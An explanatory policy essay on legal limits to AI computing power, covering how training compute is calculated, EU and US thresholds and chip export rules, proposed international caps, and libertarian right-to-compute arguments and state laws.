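# Limits on computing power for AI: the libertarian objection and the risk of regulatory capture

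## Computing power as something the law can measure

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some governments now attach legal duties to AI models above a certain amount of compute, the United States restricts exports of the chips that supply it, and some researchers want an international ban on training beyond a fixed amount. Libertarians object that limits on compute take away a person's freedom to own and use a computer. Other critics argue that legal compute thresholds protect the large AI companies from their rivals. The strength of each objection depends on the measure and on exactly what it counts.

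### From chip speed to a training total

A computer trains an AI model by doing arithmetic, nearly all of it additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in the whole training process, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (19 followed by 19 zeros) in a week at that speed.

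Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and they do not run at top speed throughout. The European Commission (2025), the executive body of the European Union (EU), therefore gives AI companies a formula with four factors:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. The Commission applies the formula to a small language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, or 1.33 billion chip-seconds (N × L). The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s and the Commission assumes a utilization of 50%, so the total is 1.33 × 10⁹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10²³). At the same speed and utilization, training that uses 10²⁵ FLOP would take a little over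 three weeks on 10,000 H100s and more than 600 years on one.

The H100 also serves as a unit of computing capacity. Chips differ in speed, so a rule on how many someone may hold needs a common measure. Analysts therefore convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. Two chips that each have half the capacity of an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

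### Training a model and running one

Developers build a large model in stages. In pre-training, the computer processes an enormous body of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a narrower set of examples or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a good score. People then use the model, a phase engineers call inference.

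Using a model once takes far less compute than training it. The European Commission notes that for many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens thus took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The factor of six covers a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to correct the parameters. Running the model requires only the forward pass, which by the usual rule of thumb takes two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model therefore needs about 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP, one ten-billionth of the training compute, so a home computer that could never finish the training may still run the finished model at a tolerable speed.

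Outsiders can run a model on their own hardware only if somebody has published its parameters. An open-weight model is one whose developer has done this, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the memory needed, and many open-weight models are much smaller.

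A company that serves the public may have a model that answers hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that all those answers together can take up to several orders of magnitude more compute than training the model. A rule that applies only to training compute doesn't cover this use, or anything the owner of a home computer does with a downloaded model short of training it further.

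Researchers and regulators differ on what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The European Commission counts much more when deciding whether the EU's strictest duties apply to a model. It includes post-training and the compute used to generate non-public artificial training data, even data the developer later discarded. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any older model that the new one learned from, and it accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. The wider count has become more important since 2024. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

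### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators could instead sort AI models by what they can do, or by how many people use them. But a test of abilities needs a trained model, and nobody can count users before release. Developers know the training compute earlier. A company about to commit thousands of chips to one job plans the job in detail, and Erben and colleagues estimate that it can typically tell one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins whether the model will pass a given line. Compute is also hard to fake downward. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test and keep its abilities otherwise intact, whereas a developer who cuts the training compute, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. (Better methods do reduce the compute that a given ability requires, year by year.)

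Outsiders can also estimate the figure roughly. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight small models from parameter counts, token counts and chip hours. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, can see how much chip time a customer has used without looking at the customer's data or model. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the two methods of calculation for each model, investigate any model that performs too well for its reported compute, and protect whistleblowers. They also note that EU law does not clearly entitle the regulator to the cloud companies' records. The largest developers publish little about their models. Among the makers of the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the study found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information on its training. Outside estimates are therefore weakest for some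 of the models that regulators care most about.

Chips are also physical objects. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is in one place at a time, and large numbers of chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity. They also come from very few factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A government that wants to know who could train a very large model can start by tracing chips through the supply chain. The brief acknowledges ways around this, such as smuggling chips or renting capacity in a data center abroad.

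Compute also tracks the cost of training a model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP. These estimates assume what they call a rather optimistic rental price and exclude staff and preliminary experiments. A threshold that high, they argue, would not affect startups and university researchers.

### A first filter

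Compute is only an indirect indicator of danger, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that it measures danger directly. They connect the two in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, although performance on some tasks jumps suddenly and on a few has declined as models grew. Greater abilities tend to go with greater risk, but risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Each of these relationships is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is looser than any one of them.

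Some dangerous models are small. MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for new drugs, is normally set to avoid toxic ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers reversed that setting and had a list of tens of thousands of possible poisons in less than six hours. A computing threshold meant for large general-purpose models would miss such a tool, and many models above the threshold may be harmless.

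Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute as an "initial filter". They think that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and perhaps take a few precautions that it may drop if they prove unnecessary. The test results, not the compute, should then determine which safeguards the law requires. They cite existing rules of the same type. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full assessment of a contaminant only after finding that it exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to study the systemic risks they pose. They add that most AI law should not refer to compute, since discrimination in hiring or a breach of copyright does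 not depend on the size of the model.

The 2025 paper was partly an answer to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had questioned in 2024 whether training compute tracks risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and abilities has weakened, because developers now gain a good deal from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. They still recommend thresholds, but for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any one time, since identifying models at a fixed level of ability gets harder as training methods improve. A rough measure may well be good enough for that narrower task.

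### Thresholds, caps and chip controls

People who argue about "compute limits" often mean different measures. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. The first such threshold was in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The main example today is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act sets no upper limit on training compute. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

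A compute cap is an amount of computing power that no one may exceed, or that a developer may exceed only with a permit. The caps discussed here are only proposals. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability would probably end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits all training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have already passed the upper limit, since the proposal cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes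 that an international agency agree a limit with member countries and give it legal force there. The agency could lower the limit later as algorithms improve.

A chip control is a rule on who may make, buy, hold, move or use AI chips. The US government previously presumed it would refuse applications to export the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. It now reviews them case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, that an independent laboratory will test the chips, and that the buyer will screen remote users. The rule defines the chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth. It sets no threshold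 for the total computation used to train a model, and it binds exporters regardless of what the buyer intends to compute.

Scher and colleagues combine their cap with a control on chips, because inspectors could hardly enforce the cap without knowing where the chips are. Their proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed and utilization in the Commission's example, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold for approval and about four years to reach the cap.

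### The two objections

The liberty objection is that people should be free to own computing equipment and run what they like on it unless the government has a strong reason to stop them. A limit on compute restricts everyone in advance, including the great majority who would harm nobody, and a limit that starts with data centers may later be extended to ordinary computers. The objection applies mainly to caps, which forbid some uses of one's own machines, and to chip controls that govern who may buy or keep the hardware. It applies less directly to thresholds, which add duties to training but do not forbid it.

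The capture objection is that duties which begin at a given amount of compute burden challengers more than leading firms, and so protect the leading firms from competition. Large companies then have a motive to lobby for such rules and to shape them. When an industry steers its own regulation toward its interest and away from the public's, this is called regulatory capture. The objection is usually made against thresholds, but it also applies to caps with permits and to chip licences, where an official decides which companies may go ahead.

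## Which chip rules could reach a home computer

The liberty objection is strongest against a rule that restricts home computers. Whether a rule does so depends on which chips it covers and whom it binds. Current American chip controls bind companies that export chips or move them around abroad, and the bills before Congress in December 2026 would do much the same. Two proposed international agreements would go further and restrict chips inside the countries that sign, though they treat small owners very differently.

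### Gaming cards and data-center chips

A home computer does most of its AI work on the graphics card, whose chip is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Most AI chips in data centers are also GPUs, so a rule on all GPUs would cover millions of ordinary computers. American export law avoids this with a test based on what the maker designed and marketed the chip for. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy from before the release of GPT-5, a company needs a licence to send high-end gaming cards to China. The cards qualify for an exception, however, because their makers do not design or market them for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can refuse the exception.

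Gaming and data-center chips can do many of the same jobs. By the study's estimates, a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU and offers three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Data-center GPUs make up for their higher price when training big models, which they do about three times as fast, partly because they move data in and out of memory faster. IAPS expected that lead to grow to about five times by 2035. Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards with more memory for AI work.

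IAPS estimated that a determined Chinese buyer could gather hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of gaming cards over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the leading developers. It nevertheless advised the Bureau to keep the distinction between consumer and data-center chips for now, since nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It also wanted the Bureau to deny the exception to any future card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs, and chipmakers to design gaming cards that differ more clearly from data-center chips.

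An export control could affect home computers in the United States without binding anyone there. If a chipmaker weakens a card to keep it exportable and sells the same design everywhere, American buyers get the weaker card too. Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, although IAPS points to a commercial motive as well, since businesses that can't use cheap cards for AI have to buy expensive ones.

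### The rules on sales to China

Scott Alexander thinks people object to proposed chip rules while ignoring existing ones. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he lists five requirements that the US government introduced in January 2026. Chipmakers must check their customers and show that the customers check theirs. They must certify that customers will not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips without telling the government. They must also vouch for the physical security of the site and send the chips to an independent laboratory.

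The rule on sales to China and Macau does contain these requirements, but they bind far fewer people than a reader of the list might expect. They apply only to a company that wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to consider its export application on the merits. The rule loosened export controls by making the checks a condition of sales that the government would otherwise have blocked. The Bureau expected it to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

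Some of the checks are also less strict than they sound. The laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The condition on model parameters applies where the foreign buyer rents out computing power to others, and the exporter must also list the remote users the buyer intends to serve in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The rule does not apply to an American who buys a computer from an American shop.

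Alexander mentions later in the essay that the requirements were part of a plan to sell chips to China. But he presents them as evidence that his readers already live under heavy surveillance, and they are poor evidence for that. Because the January rule didn't impose these checks on purchases at home, they can't show that Americans have accepted them there. They do show that an agency can write detailed checks on chip sales without troubling ordinary owners.

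A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It deals with Chinese companies that use the internet to access American chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

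The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or its ultimate parent company in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exemption. A supplier now has to apply for a licence to send AI chips to a university in São Paulo, but not to one in Chicago.

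### Bills on location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop chip smuggling, sounds more like surveillance of private machines than any rule yet in force, because one way to comply would be to make a chip's location traceable. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism for verifying a chip's location before anyone exported the chip or transferred it within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version as giving the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's site.

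Both versions apply to chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, so the duty never applies to a card that stays in the United States. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, complains that the bill is too weak because inspections at predictable intervals give smugglers time to move the chips.

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the committee vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By November the Senate had added the bill and two related ones to its version of the annual defense act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips and block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at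 least 18 months. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final defense package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text. The package looks likely to pass, since a defense act has passed every year for half a century. But in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at most a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass.

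Nvidia has started on its own location checks, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia now plans to require some customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to install software that can show US auditors where the chips are.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Proposals for international agreements reach further because they cover domestic chips as well as exports. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty keeps the training limits of the institute's longer report, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same limit on unmonitored chips. MIRI describes the numbers as best guesses. Scher and colleagues explain that they set the training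 limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount can achieve.

The draft also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and it defines post-training to include any further work on a model that existed before the treaty. A government would have to report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before the run began, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without asking permission.

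The hardware limit applies to any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on a job together. Owners could keep smaller sets where they are, unmonitored, as long as they did not combine them, move them between sites to avoid inspectors or use them for banned training. MIRI notes that individuals rarely own $500,000 worth of chips, and that 16 is twice the eight that the book calls clearly safe.

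The draft is less clear about gaming cards. It defines AI chips as ones designed primarily for AI, but then includes GPUs without qualification and adds that hardware built for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it. MIRI leaves the precise definition to an annex. The definition matters because several of the draft's duties have no 16-chip minimum. Governments would have to give the agency 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, including domestic ones. The agency would track every sale, though sales would be presumed allowed, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. If gaming cards are AI chips, a teenager who sells an old card to a neighbor would be making a transfer that requires advance notice to the agency. MIRI presumably doesn't want this, since it leaves small holdings unmonitored, but the annex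 would have to rule it out, and a libertarian could reasonably ask for that exclusion in writing.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. Alexander, who wrote a small part of it but is not a co-author, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and put them all in licensed data centers that each side could inspect. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centers are hard to hide and chipmakers have customer records.

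Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centers that house them would all have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell their chips. Data centers would have to meet high security standards, and their chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them. Alexander's account includes no exemption for small holdings. MIRI's draft would let a small company keep two H100s on its own premises, but under Plan A, as Alexander describes it, those chips would seem to have to be kept in a licensed data center.

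The plan does not cover ordinary consumer hardware at first. Alexander's rule of thumb is that a device costing less than $40,000 does not contain an H100, because the chip alone costs that much. The forecasters worry little about laptops and phones because ordinary chips work poorly together on a training job. They estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips.

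That reasoning holds only while the world's stock of consumer chips stays near its present size. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, Plan A would consider having governments cap the output of consumer chips and let makers trade the permits, or having makers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Governments might also do both, capping the old designs but not the new ones. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI sets off an economic boom.

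Alexander reassures readers that nobody would confiscate a laptop or require a licence for one, and that buyers would at most pay a tax. That is fair about confiscation, but a cap raises the price for every buyer, including people who have never trained a model. He counts the tax among the plan's substantial costs, although he expects it to be brief. A redesign that worked as intended would have little effect on most users, but it would restrict hobbyists who want to train models on a new computer. Plan A's later ban on training new open-weight models might matter more to a hobbyist than either measure.

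### How much a home computer can train

If a top gaming card has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a fifth of an H100's, and averages 35% of its peak around the clock, it performs 7 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ in a year. In the table, the H100s also run at 35% of their peak, so their times are longer than those calculated earlier at 50%.

| Training compute | What applies at this level | One gaming card | Four gaming cards | Eight H100s | 16 H100s |
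|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins in MIRI's draft | 4.5 years | 1.1 years | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training in the same draft | 45 years | 11 years | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training in the same draft | 450 years | 110 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties under the EU's AI Act | 4,500 years | 1,100 years | 110 years | 57 years |
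| 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold in some American state laws | 45,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,100 years | 570 years |

The gaming card's speed is an assumption and could be set higher. If the card trained at a third of the speed of an H100, in line with IAPS's ratio, its training times would fall by about two-fifths. One card would then take under three years to reach 10²² FLOP and still about 275 years to reach 10²⁴. In other respects, the table overstates what a home computer can do, because a single card lacks the memory to train a very large model and four cards in a home lose time passing data to one another.

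Most of what hobbyists do with models is far smaller. Adapting an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 100 million tokens of one's own text would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The gaming card would need about 19 hours, if the job fitted into its memory. The total would be about 1/2,000 of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

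Someone who could never cross MIRI's first threshold with a home computer could cross it in a few days by renting chips. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million in chip rental for 10²⁵ FLOP implies about $7,000 for 10²² FLOP. Even if their optimistic price is too low, a well-paid enthusiast could afford the rental.

### Who would be affected

None of these measures would do much harm to someone who only plays games. Export controls might lead to a weaker card, and Plan A's cap might one day make a card more expensive. MIRI's draft would affect gamers only if the annex counted their cards as AI chips. A hobbyist with four cards is in much the same position, except that Plan A's redesigned chips would prevent training on a new machine. Exceeding 16 H100-equivalents would take about 80 of the gaming cards assumed here, or about 50 at IAPS's ratio, and hardly anyone has that many at home.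 A gaming café or an animation studio might, and under a broad definition of AI chips it would have to declare its premises to an international agency even if it never trained a model.

University laboratories would reach MIRI's limits sooner. A group could keep one server of eight H100s without monitoring, but would need approval for any training run that used the whole server for more than about six weeks. The draft also counts chips in the same location together, and MIRI gives three such servers in one building as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring. Three unconnected research groups in one building could therefore break the limit with one server each, and might have to move their servers to an inspected site or give one up.

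Small companies that build their own models have the most to lose among the four groups. The 3.8-billion-parameter model that the European Commission used as an example took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. A company with 16 H100s could train one like it in about five months. MIRI's draft would let the company keep its chips but make it wait for permission to start training. Under Plan A, the company would have to register as a buyer and probably house its chips in someone else's licensed data center.

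## The claimed right to own and use a computer

A small company that has to wait for permission to train a model loses time and money. Libertarians think it also suffers a wrong, because the government has stopped it from doing something it has a right to do. Their argument has four premises:

1. People have a strong right to own and use general-purpose computers.
2. Limits on compute infringe that right.
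3. Only a serious risk to others, shown by evidence, could justify infringing it.
4. Nobody has shown such a risk.

Limits on compute are therefore wrong.

Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, come close to this argument. Both work for the Abundance Institute, a policy group that campaigns for right-to-compute laws. They want the government to justify any restriction on lawful computing with a narrow and compelling reason. One of their examples of a violation is a family being told that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval.

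Someone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. A person can agree that the right exists and still doubt premises 3 and 4, which are about risk and proof. But premise 1 is about computers, while premise 2 is about compute, which may mean one machine or thousands. A family's server and a hall of 10,000 H100s are both computing equipment, and the argument covers the hall only if the right in premise 1 extends to equipment on that scale.

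### Property

Someone who buys a computer and runs it at home takes nothing from anyone. The seller agreed to the price, the owner pays for the electricity, and the computation happens inside the machine. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, held that owners may do as they like with their property so long as they don't violate other people's rights. For example, the owner of a knife may leave it anywhere except in somebody else's body. On this view, a computer's owner needs no advance permission to use it, and the state may act only when a particular use wrongs someone.

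The argument that using a computer affects nobody else works best for a machine in a bedroom. The owner of a large data center can't make that claim, because the data center draws on a shared power grid, may use a lot of local water for cooling, and can be loud enough to disturb the neighbors.

Property is also a weak basis for a case in federal court. Since the late 1930s, federal judges have generally upheld economic regulation if the legislature had some rational basis for it. An owner whose chips the government seized could demand compensation, but one who only had to register them or get a permit would probably lose. Advocates want new state laws partly because those laws would make the government prove much more to justify a restriction.

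### Thought and speech

People also use computers to think and to speak. Barkley's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025) describes the computer as an amplifier of human cognition, like the abacus and the slide rule before it. Barkley concludes that a right to compute extends an old right to computers, just as freedom of speech came to cover the internet.

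Two American cases about encryption give this view some support. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules then treated such programs as munitions, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations, but it stressed that it was not holding all software to be expression. It later withdrew the opinion to have a larger panel rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not a binding precedent.

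Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even if most people can't. But code also makes a computer do things, so the court said the government could restrict it for a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, if the restriction went no further than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

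Neither case settles whether the government may limit hardware. The rules kept Bernstein and Junger from publishing what they wanted to tell others, but buying a chip doesn't in itself communicate anything. A limit on H100-equivalents would also apply regardless of what the chips are used for, and courts are more lenient toward rules that restrict speech only as a side effect. A ban on publishing a model's parameters would be closer to the two cases, although nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code.

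Libertarians may get more help from *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink used in publications. Paper, like a chip, isn't speech, but a government that controls paper can put pressure on the press. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth of paper and ink each year, so only a few large publishers paid, and the Court counted that against the tax. But the Court objected mainly to Minnesota singling out the press, and it accepted that newspapers must pay general taxes like any other business. A limit on chips would likewise apply to banks and oil companies. A cap on AI training is more open to challenge, because it restricts one use of the chips and the models it blocks include ones that produce text.

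### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has written both grounds into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a fundamental right to own and use technological tools from the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. Any government action that restricts the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

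The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply, which they normally reserve for laws that burden a fundamental right or classify people by race. A narrowly tailored rule restricts little beyond what its purpose requires. The Montana Legislature defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve. Its examples are risk policies for critical infrastructure run by AI, fraud and deception, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centers. The list is open-ended, so a government may argue for other interests.

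The definition of computational resources is so broad that, read literally, it covers a filing cabinet. It includes hardware, software, networks and any other tool, digital or analog, that helps people process or store information. Government actions include laws, permits, conditions and administrative practices that restrict the common or intended use of these resources by the owner or the owner's guests.

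An earlier version of the Montana bill accepted only public health or safety as grounds for a restriction. Lawmakers dropped those words, which let the state cite more reasons. They also replaced a requirement that AI-controlled infrastructure have shutdown capabilities with a requirement for a written risk policy. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which recommends the law to Michigan, still says the law contains the health-or-safety wording and a shutdown mechanism.

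The right is weaker than it sounds. The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass a compute limit that overrides it. The act protects only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. The courts make the final decision on what the state constitution protects. The central sentence is also ambiguous where it says that restricting computing "infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could take this to mean that every restriction infringes those rights, or it could require each challenger to prove that a particular restriction does. In the second case, the act adds little to the protection the constitution already gives.

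In practice, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) mainly constrains agencies, counties and cities. The state code places it in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. Like any state law, it cannot override federal law, so export controls and any federal law implementing a treaty like MIRI's would apply in Montana as they do elsewhere.

The act also doesn't bind private companies. A cloud company can turn a customer away, and a chipmaker can restrict what people do with its software. In 2017, for example, Nvidia changed the software licence for its gaming cards to forbid most use in data centres. The act preserves copyright remedies, so a Montanan who broke those terms probably couldn't use the right to compute as a defence.

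### Other states

Montana appears to be the only state with a right-to-compute law as of December 2026. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, offers other states nearly the same text in its *Right to Compute Act*. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, hoped this would encourage more states to act.

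New Hampshire's legislators considered two versions of a right to compute. One was an amendment to the state constitution, which would have bound the legislature itself. FastDemocracy reports that a House committee opposed it 17–0 and the House rejected it on 7 January 2026. The other, the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), was an ordinary bill much like Montana's. A committee backed it 15–0 and the House passed it in March, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. The votes don't show the members' reasons, but the House may have preferred a statutory right because it could change it later.

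An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy. The Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page listed no vote by the full House as of August, and the bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends this month. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was still in committee in March 2026. A Virginia committee postponed a related bill to the next session, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks the state's politics.

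### A register of large clusters

If a Montana agency ordered anyone who keeps more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to register them, the owner of a cluster could challenge the order under the full test in Montana's act. The act would have little effect on the same rule if the state legislature passed it, and none if Congress did. Registration is a milder requirement than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, under which those chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

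A register would probably count as a restriction under the act. The agency might argue that it restricts nothing, since the owner fills in a form and carries on as before. The owner would reply that the act covers conditions on use, and that running an unregistered cluster would now be illegal. The agency would then have to name a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths would surely qualify, although the act doesn't list it as an example, but a general wish to know who owns powerful computers would not.

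Necessity would be harder to prove. MIRI itself describes the figure of 16 as a best guess. A register in one state might also achieve little, because an owner could move the servers to Idaho or rent chips online. A single state would find it hard to justify a measure that works only if many governments adopt it.

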